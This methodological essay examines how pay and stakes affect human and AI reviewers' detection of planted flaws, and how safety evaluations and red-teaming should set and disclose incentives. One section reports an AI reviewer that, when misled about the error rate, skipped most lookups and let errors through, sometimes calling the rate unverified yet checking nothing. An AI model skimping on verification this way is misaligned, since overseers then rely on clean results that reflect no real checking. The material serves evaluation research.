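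Here is an example with invented numbers. In the first part of the experiment, reviewers catch 33% of the planted flaws in 5 minutes per item, 50% in 10 minutes, 63% in 20 and 68% in 40. A smooth curve through these points gives 60% at 16 minutes. When the researchers then vary the stakes, low-stakes reviewers take 10 minutes and catch 50%, while high-stakes reviewers take 16 minutes and catch 52%.

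The high stakes seem to have gained only 2 percentage points. But reviewers who spent 16 minutes should have caught 60%, so the gain has two parts:

52 − 50 = (60 − 50) + (52 − 60) = 10 − 8

The extra time added 10 points, and something else took away 8.

The 8-point loss could come from pressure or from a change in the flagging threshold. Suppose reviewers on the curve wrongly flag 10% of sound items at 16 minutes. If the high-stakes group also wrongly flags 10%, its sensitivity (d′) is about 1.3 instead of the expected 1.5, so those reviewers are worse at telling flawed items from sound ones. If the group wrongly flags only 7%, its d′ is about 1.5, as expected, and those reviewers have only become more reluctant to flag. The researchers should therefore trace the curve for false alarms as well as catches.

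The breakdown also depends on the order in which researchers make the comparison. Suppose that high-stakes reviewers would catch 44% in 10 minutes and 52% in 16. The extra six minutes then add 10 points at low stakes but only 8 at high stakes, and the pressure subtracts 6 points at 10 minutes but 8 at 16. Both 10 − 8 and 8 − 6 are therefore correct breakdowns of the total change of 2 points.

Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, discuss the same problem in surveys about political candidates. A candidate's race may affect votes directly, or because voters guess the candidate's party from it. They combine an experiment that randomly varies both race and party with another that asks different people to guess the party. They warn that researchers can't isolate the effect of those guesses by comparing a survey that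 states the party with one that leaves it out, because the difference also includes any interaction between race and party.

For reviewers, the equivalent interaction is that high stakes change how productive each minute is. Researchers can measure this by assigning times to high-stakes reviewers too, which gives a second curve. This costs more, but it shows directly whether reviewers make fewer catches in the same 16 minutes when the stakes are high.

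### Why researchers have to assign the time

A simpler method is to let reviewers choose how long they spend and check whether the slower ones are more accurate. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) did something similar, using time as a proxy for effort, and found that online workers who spent longer generally did better work. The researchers took this as evidence that the tasks were "effort-responsive", meaning that extra effort improves the result. They may be right, but conscientious workers might take longer and also do better work for reasons other than the extra time.

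In the emissions-checking study by Beck and colleagues, people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong, and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. Yet in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and the experimental conditions, people who took longer were more accurate. They missed fewer errors but also changed more figures that had been right. A reviewer may spend a long time on an item because they are careful or because the item is hard, and these two causes push the correlation between time and accuracy in opposite directions.

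Randomly assigning the stakes doesn't solve this problem. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) explains that random assignment identifies the total effect of a treatment, but not how much of that effect passes through a particular intermediate step. Measuring that part requires the step itself to be as good as randomly assigned, which is much less plausible when people choose it.

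Psychologists have assigned response times for decades, mostly in tasks that last about a second. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews these methods and argues that an average from a single condition mixes people's strategy with the difficulty of the task. In one of Heitz's own experiments, people with high and low working memory capacity had to identify a letter surrounded by distracting letters, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups were guessing at the shortest response times and seemed equally accurate at the longest, but their accuracy rose at different rates in between. Comparing the groups at only one speed could have made them look equal or very different, depending on the speed.

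Heitz also simulated an experiment in which accuracy rose from 50% to 70% to 90% as the deadline got longer. Within each deadline, slower answers could be more, less or equally accurate, depending on whether mistakes tended to be fast or slow. Natural variation in people's times can therefore give the wrong curve for accuracy against time, even when assigned time has a large effect.

Three time limits are enough to fit a curve, but Heitz notes that five to eight are common. The limits should cover a wider range than people would choose for themselves. People guess if the limit is far too short, and a very generous limit has no effect. If each person works under several limits, the order should be random, because otherwise the effect of practice could be mistaken for the benefit of extra time.

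Even before anyone varies the stakes, a curve that's flat between 10 and 40 minutes shows that paying people to take longer won't help. In data from two perceptual tasks, *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) found that going from the lowest quarter of rewards to the highest improved performance by up to 23.6% on a task with dots, but by only about 2% on a harder task with angles.

### Imposed time and chosen time

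The two-stage method assumes that 16 minutes of review are equally productive whether a researcher imposes them or a reviewer chooses them. This is doubtful because a reviewer who has to spend 16 minutes on an easy item may find the flaw in four and then wait, while one who is free to choose can use the remaining time on a harder item.

Deadlines may also change how people decide. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, explain that to earn the most, people should accept weaker evidence as a deadline approaches, because a doubtful answer is better than none. A judgement made just before a deadline might therefore be less accurate than one that took equally long without a deadline.

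People may not use all the time they are given. *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* describes an experiment in which 21 people judged the direction of moving dots, earning money for right answers and losing it for wrong ones. In one condition, taking longer than 1.4 seconds also brought a penalty ten times as large as the one for a wrong answer. With this deadline, their typical response time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds, half of the time allowed, and their accuracy fell from 86.8% to 77.8%. Researchers should record the time people use as well as the limit, because plotting the lower accuracy at 1.4 seconds would misrepresent how accuracy changes with time spent.

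Experimenters can make people use the time by accepting answers only after a signal. According to Heitz, an experiment that compared signals with deadlines in the same people found surprisingly similar curves, although performance was somewhat lower with signals. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about reviews that take 16 minutes.

The low-stakes reviewers who choose their own time provide a partial check. In the example, they take 10 minutes and catch 50%, as the curve predicts. If they had caught 56%, the researchers would know that chosen time was more productive than imposed time, at least around 10 minutes.

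If reviewers wait idly during some of the time imposed on them, that time is less productive than time they choose to spend, and the curve is too low. For example, if calm reviewers who chose to spend 16 minutes would catch 63% instead of 60%, the high-stakes group lost 11 points instead of 8. The method would then understate the harm from pressure. It could also make a harmless incentive appear to improve performance beyond the effect of the extra time.

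### Planted flaws as a measuring tool

Seeded flaws can motivate reviewers, but experiments use them mainly as an answer key, and it helps to know exactly where each flaw is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long answers about medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts confirmed that some answers were right and marked the specific errors in others. Recchia and colleagues point out that research on overseeing AI has mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and far less often whether they find the actual problem.

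The distinction matters especially when stakes change how readily people flag. A reviewer who flags 30% of answers without reading them will still catch about 30% of the flawed ones. If reviewers must also mark the faulty step, few of these guesses will count. But the extra work of marking a step can discourage flagging, so every group in the experiment should face the same requirement.

Planted flaws can be unrealistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that the fake weapons in airport X-ray images sometimes look wrong, which could make threat image projection less effective. In the study, screeners rated a representative sample of the images for visible signs of editing. Researchers who plant flaws in AI outputs could ask a few reviewers to guess which flaws are artificial.

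The items assumed to be sound also need checking. If some contain natural flaws that nobody has noticed, the most careful reviewers will find them, and their correct reports will count as false alarms. An incentive that made reviewers more careful could then appear to make them less accurate.

### A test on AI reviewers

*Counting the Bandages*, the October 2026 paper with the penalty of 10 hours for a missed error, applied a version of this method to an AI reviewer rather than to people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs on three companies. Each brief contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up lines from the companies' official filings, and nine lookups covered everything. A server counted the lookups, so effort was much easier to measure than it would be in people.

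The researcher first fixed the number of lookups on briefs that all contained an error. As described near the start, the catch rate rose from zero with no lookups to 100% with nine. A curve that rose quickly and then levelled off fitted the results slightly better than a straight line, but the test used only 25 briefs at each of the four lookup levels.

The reviewer then chose how many lookups to make after learning how often the briefs contained errors. Its instructions said that a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 600 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. When the true error rate was 2%, three-quarters of the reviews included no lookups. At 5%, about half included a full check, and at 10% and above, all of them did. Only 4% of reviews included one to eight lookups.

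Next, the researcher led the reviewer to believe that 3% of briefs contained errors, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer's average number of lookups fell from about 9 to less than 2, and it let an error through in 9 of 40 briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

The reviewer might have missed these errors because it looked up fewer figures, or because it also became worse at noticing errors in the figures it did look up. The curve can separate these explanations, but only if we apply it to each review before averaging. The misled reviewer averaged 1.85 lookups, but 29 of the 40 reviews included none, so hardly any review resembled the average. A straight line between the measured points gives a catch rate of about 39% at 1.85 lookups, while the reviewer caught only 3 of the 12 errors, or 25%. Because so few reviews were near that average, the gap does not by itself show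 that the reviewer got worse at the task.

The planned statistical test compared the miss rate with the rate predicted from the reviewer's lower effort. The miss rate was 3 percentage points lower than predicted, with a 95% interval from 15 points lower to 10 points higher. The extra misses therefore seem to have come from reduced checking, though the interval doesn't rule out a loss as large as the 8 points in the invented example.

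The lookup records are more convincing. In all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing an error, the reviewer corrected it. All 16 missed errors came from reviews that never looked at such a line. (These totals include another version of the test, which told the reviewer to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.)

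The test is relevant to how stakes might affect effort, because underestimating the flaw rate makes each reward seem smaller. But the researcher never changed the stakes, and an AI model following a list of prices can't show whether a person would panic about losing a day's pay. The model also worked on only one kind of task, and the study was too small to detect modest effects. Only the design carries over to studies of people.

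### What to record

A study of human reviewers should record several measures, since each can mislead on its own:

| Measure | What it helps to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Whether people worked longer | Includes breaks and time spent worrying |
| Checks made, such as sources opened | Whether people looked at more evidence | People can open a source without reading it |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Whether people got better at telling flawed items from sound ones | Needs an answer key for both kinds of item |
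| Flagging threshold | Whether people became readier to flag | Needs the same answer key |
| Confidence in each verdict | Whether people knew which verdicts were doubtful | People use confidence scales differently |

The usual measure of the threshold is −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)], where z is the function used to calculate d′. It is 0 for a neutral reviewer, positive for one who is reluctant to flag, and negative for one who flags readily. If reviewers also rate their confidence, researchers can treat "flagged with high confidence" as a stricter threshold than "flagged at all" and check whether d′ is the same at both thresholds. Jain and colleagues asked for confidence on a four-point scale in their fact-checking study but didn't use the ratings in their analysis.

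Time spent on a task measures how long people work but not how hard. In an experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), people got 63% of answers right with a low incentive and 69% with a high one. Ten extra seconds were associated with a gain of 3.2 percentage points, so people with the high incentive would have had to spend about 19 seconds longer for time to explain the whole difference. The researchers found that time explained part of it and suggested that the rest might come from more intense attention.

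The two-stage method separates the effect of time from the combined effect of everything else, but it can't isolate the effect of concentration. In the example, harder concentration might have added 5 points while pressure took away 13, for the same net loss of 8. A record of which sources people opened, and in what order, would help to separate these effects, but no measure captures all of a person's effort.

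### Common faults

Some studies raise the stakes by swapping in more serious flaws, which may also be easier or harder to find. Even the similar-looking errors in *Counting the Bandages* differed greatly in how hard they were to find. With one to nine lookups, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error.

Hypothetical stakes are another weak substitute, because someone who only imagines a $100 penalty has no reason to spend an extra 10 minutes avoiding it. They sometimes work when the task takes little effort, such as saying which payment you would prefer. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) found that people made similar choices between earlier and later payments whether the money was real or imaginary.

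A real bonus can also be too small to matter. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI help. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, but they rarely explained how the amount was chosen. Only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. In one of those 12, the stakes made no difference to people's trust in an AI model, but the researchers cautioned that they had tested only a limited range of stakes.

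The accuracy curve is a better basis for choosing the bonus. In the example, going from 10 to 16 minutes raises the chance of catching a flaw by 10 percentage points. If half the items contain a flaw and the reviewer's time is worth 50 cents a minute, the earlier formula, R = k / (qΔ), gives a minimum bonus of $60 per catch. If a study offers $1 and finds no effect, the result is almost no evidence about larger bonuses.

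People also have to understand the pay rule. Kaur and colleagues found that only 5 of the 97 studies discussed how researchers had communicated the incentives. *Confirmation bias* included a comprehension question that asked participants what would happen if their checking proved useful.

Dropout can make a pay rule seem to change accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose a group of 100 reviewers contains 50 who catch 70% of flaws and 50 who catch 30%, so the average is 50%. The researchers announce a penalty for misses, and 30 of the weaker reviewers leave. The average among those who stay is 59%, although nobody has improved. Researchers should report how many people left each group and, if possible, measure everyone's accuracy before announcing the pay rule, so they can check whether the people who left differed from those who stayed.

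Practice can have a larger effect than pay. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when many had more fact-checking experience. If a company had introduced a bonus between the two rounds, it might have credited the bonus with a gain of nearly 8 points. Running all the groups at the same time is the safest way to avoid this mistake. Jain and colleagues also counted only each person's first 28 or 42 ratings, depending on the round, which stopped the fastest raters from dominating the results.

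### How many reviewers a study needs

Most of these studies are too small to detect the effects that an employer might care about. Suppose a bonus raises accuracy from 67% to 70%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is called 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of independent judgements they need in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

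Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false positive rate, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Detecting a difference between 67% and 70% takes about 3,750 judgements per group. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

Judgements from the same person aren't independent, because some people are consistently better than others. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation comes from these differences. If it is 0.05 and each person makes 28 judgements, the researchers must multiply the sample size by 1 + 27 × 0.05, or 2.35. They then need about 8,800 judgements in each group, from about 315 people.

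Asking each person for more judgements helps less and less:

| Judgements per person | People needed per group | Total judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 545 | 5,500 |
| 28 | 315 | 8,800 |
| 56 | 250 | 14,100 |
| 100 | 225 | 22,400 |

Even with unlimited judgements from each person, a study would need nearly 190 people per group. The researchers would know exactly how good those people were, but a small group might still happen to contain unusually good or bad reviewers.

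The analysis must also allow for these differences. *Counting the Bandages* includes simulations of studies with 16 workers who each did 15 tasks. A method that treated the tasks as independent produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time. A method that left out one worker at a time and recalculated the result achieved the intended 95%.

A study of catch rates needs more items than these numbers suggest, because only the flawed items count. To detect the difference between 52% and 60% in the two-stage example, researchers need about 600 flaws in each group, before allowing for differences between people. This assumes that the predicted 60% is as uncertain as a real group's result, which is reasonable because the curve is only an estimate. With 28 items per person and the same correlation of 0.05, the study would need about 70 people per group if half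 the items were flawed, and about 235 per group if only 10% were.

Planting many flaws therefore saves a lot of money, but it makes the experiment less like ordinary review, where flaws are rare and people may search differently. Researchers could use a high flaw rate to trace the curve cheaply, but they would need to keep the same rate when they varied the stakes. Otherwise, any difference between the two parts of the experiment could reflect the different flaw rates.

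A null result from a small study is weak evidence that incentives don't work. With 50 people per group and 28 judgements each, a study has only about a 20% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 67% to 70%. The bonus comparison by Jain and colleagues had about the same power, judging by its standard error. Suppose you think it equally likely beforehand that a bonus raises accuracy by 3 points and that it does nothing. A null result from the small study should lower your probability that the bonus works from 50% to about 46%. The same result from a study with 315 people per group should lower it from 50% to about 17%.

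Small studies can also exaggerate the effects they find. With 50 people per group, a difference has to be at least 5 points to be statistically significant, so if the true gain is 3 points, the study will either miss it or exaggerate it.

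## How evaluation protocols should set and report incentives

When a safety evaluation finds nothing wrong, the model may be safe, or the people who tested it may not have looked hard enough. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before a review, that a model has a serious flaw. If the review finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there anyway is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

where p is the chance beforehand and c is the chance that the review would have caught the flaw. (The formula assumes that somebody checks every flag, so that a sound model always ends up with a clean result.)

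| Chance that the review would have caught the flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| One in five | 17% |
| One in two | 11% |
| Nine in ten | 2.4% |

The developer could truthfully report "no flaw found" after either the first or the third review, though it learns almost nothing from the first and a great deal from the third. The catch rate c depends partly on what reviewers stand to gain by looking, so interpreting a clean result requires an estimate of c under the incentives those reviewers had.

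A similar calculation works for reviews of many separate answers. If a share q of the answers are flawed and reviewers catch a share c of the flaws, the chance of catching nothing in n answers is about e^(−nqc), which falls to 5% when nqc is about 3. A clean result therefore suggests that the flaw rate is below 3/(nc). For 3,000 answers, that limit is 0.1% if reviewers catch every flaw, 0.2% if they catch half, and 1% if they catch one in ten.

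Seeded flaws are the most direct way to estimate c, but a handful isn't enough. If reviewers catch 9 of 10 seeded flaws, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. With the same 20% starting chance, the chance of a flaw after a clean result could then be anywhere from almost zero to 10%. If they catch 90 of 100, that range narrows to about 1–4%. Both ranges understate the risk if the seeded flaws are easier to spot than natural ones.

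For red-teaming, where nobody knows how many failures exist, Rehse and colleagues propose measuring how difficult unwanted behaviour is to elicit, in terms of the money or skill it takes. They argue that no test can completely rule out such behaviour, because a model accepts so many possible inputs. "Ten experienced red-teamers failed in 200 hours" is a much more useful result than "the model resisted attack", though it still covers only what they looked for. Feffer and colleagues similarly argue that finding few harms is evidence about the red-teamers' instructions as well as the model.

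### Choosing a pay rule

An organiser has to make several choices before anyone starts work, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

| Recommendation | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Penalise the costlier error more, and budget for false alarms | Experiments with simple perceptual tasks, which support the direction better than the size of the effect |
| Pay a wage plus a bonus for verified catches | Mostly reasoning |
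| Set a minimum severity before rewarding novelty | Reasoning, prompted by two experiments in which rewarding both together seems to have backfired |
| Keep the pay rule simple | Experiments that point this way but don't isolate complexity |
| Select and train people before raising their pay | Experiments in which more effort didn't make up for missing skill, few of them on AI safety work |
| Use second reviewers | Mostly reasoning |
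| Stop when further effort finds little | Reasoning |

The organiser first has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The penalties can then be set in that proportion, but before that the organiser should run a small pilot to see how many flags will need checking. If reviewers flag 20% of 2,000 answers, a specialist who spends ten minutes on each flag will need about 67 hours. If the specialist has only 30 hours, the organiser would do better to lower the penalty for misses or give reviewers fewer answers.

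A wage pays people for the many hours in which there is nothing to find, and a bonus for verified catches gives them a reason to use those hours well. Results from the forecasting tournament suggest that paying for visible steps, such as opening sources, is riskier, so employers should record these steps but pay little for them.

Red-teamers who earn money only for successes have little reason to record what failed, and a test that finds no problems is hard to interpret without that record. An organiser can pay them for the time spent keeping a log, though this leaves less time for attacks. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes a narrower practice, in which OpenAI tells each red-teamer to document findings, usually in a specific format.

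Someone other than the red-teamer should judge how serious each finding is. Rehse and colleagues point out that developers have often asked red-teamers to rate their own success. If red-teamers earned a bonus for severity, those ratings would let them set part of their own pay.

In the same 2024 proposal, Rehse and colleagues recommended rewards that rise with both harm and novelty. This kind of rule later seemed to backfire in their own experiments. With a minimum severity, red-teamers don't have to balance harm against novelty, but they will ignore failures just below the minimum, including some that might have led to worse ones. Nobody has yet compared a minimum severity rule with the alternatives in a randomized experiment.

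A simple pay rule leaves some useful work unrewarded, but participants can act on it. An organiser can test whether they understand the rule by asking them to work out their pay for two invented results. Participants also have to believe that the organiser will follow the rule. Kaur and colleagues describe a study that promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants, then secretly paid it to everyone. People who hear about such practices may take the next promised bonus less seriously.

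Before raising pay, an organiser should find out whether the reviewers can do the task. In *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025), for example, evaluators were trained and then scored a sample dialogue, and they could continue only if their scores were close to the standard answers. A test like this costs money and turns people away. It may also select reviewers who think like the person who wrote the standard answers and so miss the same flaws.

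### Second reviewers and when to stop

Adding a second reviewer can catch more flaws than raising the bonus. In the earlier model, the $30 reviewer catches 53% of flaws, and higher pay could not raise that above 70%. Two such reviewers would catch 78% in about 29 minutes of combined time, if their misses were unrelated.

In practice, the gain will usually be smaller, because some flaws are hard for everyone. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound items, the pair will wrongly flag up to 19%. A reviewer who knows a colleague will check the same answer may also take less care, so each should work separately and earn a bonus for their own catches.

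Comparing two separate reviews also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 14 real flaws, the other finds 12, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 14, or 57%. If the second reviewer also found 57% of all the flaws, there are about 21 in total. The pair found 18 different flaws, so about 3 remain. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult flaws.

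A red-teaming organiser can use how often each kind of failure has appeared to estimate whether more work would find anything new. If red-teamers have 40 verified failures, and 4 of them are the only examples of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly 4 in 40, or 10%. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this estimate.

The pay rule can make the estimate misleading, though. If red-teamers earn the same for every failure, they may submit another 60 examples of familiar kinds. The estimate then drops to 4%, even though nobody has searched for new kinds. New findings could also fall because people are tired or have run out of ideas. Before stopping, it makes sense to have someone who hasn't seen the earlier attacks test for a few hours. If that person finds nothing new either, the organiser can compare the cost of another day with the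 harm that one more finding might prevent.

### When the stakes in use differ from the stakes in the test

Reviewers in a study may try harder than a company's ordinary staff, because they know researchers are watching and the work lasts only an hour or two. They may also care less, since they can't lose their job over a missed flaw and will never meet the people it hurts. It isn't obvious in advance which effect will be larger.

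Kaur and colleagues found that 36 of 97 studies of people working with AI advice used incentives for a stated purpose, usually to make the experiment more like real life. A bonus can help with that, but one that rewards the behaviour under study can also change it. If a company wants to know how often its staff accept wrong AI advice, a bonus for correctly overruling the AI will make the problem look smaller than it is. The bonus would be reasonable if the company planned to introduce it for everyone.

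Red-teamers are likely to have weaker incentives than real attackers. Feffer and colleagues report that participants' pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work. A criminal who could steal $100,000 with a successful attack has reason to work much longer. Suppose a skilled person has a 35% chance of breaking a safeguard in 10 hours and an 89% chance in 100 hours. A red-teamer who stops after 10 hours will probably report that the safeguard held, while an attacker who continues for 100 hours will probably break it.

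There may also be many more attackers than red-teamers. If each person independently has a 10% chance of success, five red-teamers will all fail 59% of the time. After release, 50 equally capable attackers would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

Some rules make red-teamers' incentives even less like those of real attackers. Feffer and colleagues mention competitions that gave zero points to attacks with more than a set number of messages. This rewards efficiency, but real attackers face no such penalty for using more messages.

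### Testing at several stake levels

An evaluator who doesn't know how high the stakes will be in real use can test more than one level of incentive. For example, *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how well people answer questions with help from a chatbot, ran two pilots. In the first, 100 people received $5 for finishing and nothing extra for correct answers. In the second, 60 people were offered a reward for correct answers, partly to check whether it would tempt them to cheat with outside tools.

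Conversations were slightly longer with the reward, and the researchers saw no sign of cheating. They concluded that their results weren't overly sensitive to the choice and kept the reward for the main study. The comparison is fairly weak, because the pilots ran one after the other and the second covered only the mathematics questions. But it cost little, and readers learn more from it than they would from a single pay level.

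A stronger version would work like this:

1. Choose one level close to the stakes that reviewers will face in ordinary work, and one well above it. Add a third in between if the budget allows, because performance can rise with pay and then fall.
2. Randomly assign people to the levels, and run all the levels at the same time with the same items.
3. Measure catches, false alarms and time at each level.
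4. Report what a clean result would mean at each level, without averaging them.

Suppose reviewers catch 50% of flaws at the lower incentive level and 65% at the higher one. If the chance of a serious flaw was 20% before the review, a clean result reduces it to 11% at the lower level and 8% at the higher one. A company whose staff work at the lower level should use the 11% estimate. The evaluator would need about 170 flaws at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and more to account for differences between reviewers.

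Evaluation protocols should also report red-teamers' hours and success rate at each reward level. If a tenfold larger prize produces no more successes, that is some reassurance about attackers with similar rewards. But it is weak evidence about a prize a thousand times larger, which might attract different people.

### What current guidance asks people to disclose

NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, has a checklist for papers that involve human participants. It asks whether the paper includes the full instructions and details of any compensation, and says that workers should earn at least the local minimum wage. The compensation details can be brief. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), a study of AI agents for drug discovery, reports that four practising chemists answered 28 questions as part of their normal work, with no separate pay. Readers can tell from this that no extra money depended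 on the answers, though the chemists may still have cared about their reputations.

The NeurIPS question is mainly about fair treatment of participants, so it doesn't specifically cover whether pay depended on results. The template by Kaur and colleagues does, with entries for the purpose of the incentives, the reason for the base pay, the hourly rate, the largest possible bonus, how performance determined the bonus, and the average and median amounts people earned. A total, such as the roughly $2,100 given in *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation*, can't show what each person earned or what they had to do to earn it.

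*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a 28-criterion standard for developers' reports on tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. For full credit, a report that relies on human graders must state their number and qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, and what the grading instructions contained. If testers tried to get around a model's safeguards, the report must also describe how rigorous the attempts were, for instance by giving the time spent. The sample answer lists 240 person-hours over six weeks.

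STREAM is designed for benchmark tests, and meeting it isn't sufficient for a report on red-teaming. However, its rule on sensitive details would also work well for red-teaming. A developer can leave these details out if it shares them with an independent party that vouches for them.

Developers should disclose red-teamers' instructions for the same reason they should disclose pay. Feffer and colleagues used an AI model to run 22,500 attacks with varying instructions. Against one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions were to look for "physical harm" and 5.1% of the time when the instructions were about loss of life. Part of the gap may exist because the broader category allows milder requests, and human red-teamers might respond differently. But a developer that published only one of these success rates, without the instructions, would give a misleading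 idea of the model. If the exact text would help attackers, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing its main features instead, such as its length and whether it gives examples.

Their review also gives a rough idea of current practice. For the 38 exercises with human red-teamers, its appendix lists some kind of reward for 14, the number of participants for 19, and the duration for only 9. These counts may understate disclosure, because an exercise missing from one of these lists may still have published the detail.

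System cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models, can cover testing under several kinds of incentive. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on external red teaming and a live bug bounty, both concerned with malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. An Anthropic risk report also lists a bug bounty among the safeguards for models under ASL-3, one of the company's stricter sets of protections. For each such exercise, readers need to know how pay was determined, how long participants worked and how they were chosen, because a bounty hunter who can leave after an hour has different incentives from a tester on a fixed contract.

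One advantage of bounties is that the organiser has to announce the pay rule to attract participants. The terms can also show how far a result applies. According to Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty covers the model only in Codex Desktop, so outsiders would learn little from an unclaimed prize about the model in other products.

Organisers of other exercises could commit to their rules in advance too. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), teams that test computer security agree on goals, rules of engagement and reporting requirements with the target organisation before an attack. Adding the pay and stopping rules to that agreement would address Rehse and colleagues' concern that developers who control both the incentives and the report can pick whichever versions suit them.

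### A sample disclosure

The following disclosure is for an invented evaluation of a medical chatbot. Each of 30 reviewers checked 110 answers, 10 of which contained a planted error.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose? |
| Material | 3,000 ordinary answers and 300 with planted dose errors |
| Selection and training | 41 nurses and pharmacists applied, and the 30 who passed a practice test took part after two hours of paid training |
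| Who chose and paid the reviewers | An outside testing firm, for a fixed fee from the developer |
| Instructions | Published in full, with a definition of a dangerous dose and three examples; reviewers knew that some errors were planted, but not how many |
| Pay | $40 an hour for everyone; a random half could also earn a bonus of $20 per verified catch, minus $2 per false alarm |
| Average time and earnings | 4 minutes an answer and $293 without the bonus; 5 minutes and $501 with it |
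| Planted errors caught | 90 of 150 (60%) without the bonus; 108 of 150 (72%) with it |
| False alarms | 45 of 1,500 (3%) without the bonus; 75 of 1,500 (5%) with it |
| Natural errors found | None, after two pharmacists checked all 120 flags on ordinary answers |
| Meaning of the result | The rate of dangerous answers is probably below 0.15%, or below 0.3% if natural errors are only half as likely to be caught as planted ones |
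| Difference from ordinary use | The developer's own reviewers have no bonus and rarely see an error, so they may catch fewer |
| Withheld | The planted errors, which a government institute has examined |

A reader can check the main claim from these figures. Reviewers without the bonus would have caught 60% of the errors in their 1,500 ordinary answers, and reviewers with it would have caught 72% of the errors in theirs. Together, this is equivalent to a perfect check of 1,980 answers (900 + 1,080). Dividing 3 by 1,980 gives the limit of 0.15%.

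The reader can also see that the bonus may have had a smaller effect than the catch rates suggest. With 15 reviewers in each group, and assuming that individual reviewers differ by a typical amount, the 95% interval for the 12-point gain runs from about 1 point worse to 25 points better. Sensitivity (d′) is about 2.1 without the bonus and 2.2 with it, so most of the gain would come from reviewers being more willing to flag answers. Before paying for a bonus to help its own staff catch more errors, the developer could try telling them to flag more doubtful answers.
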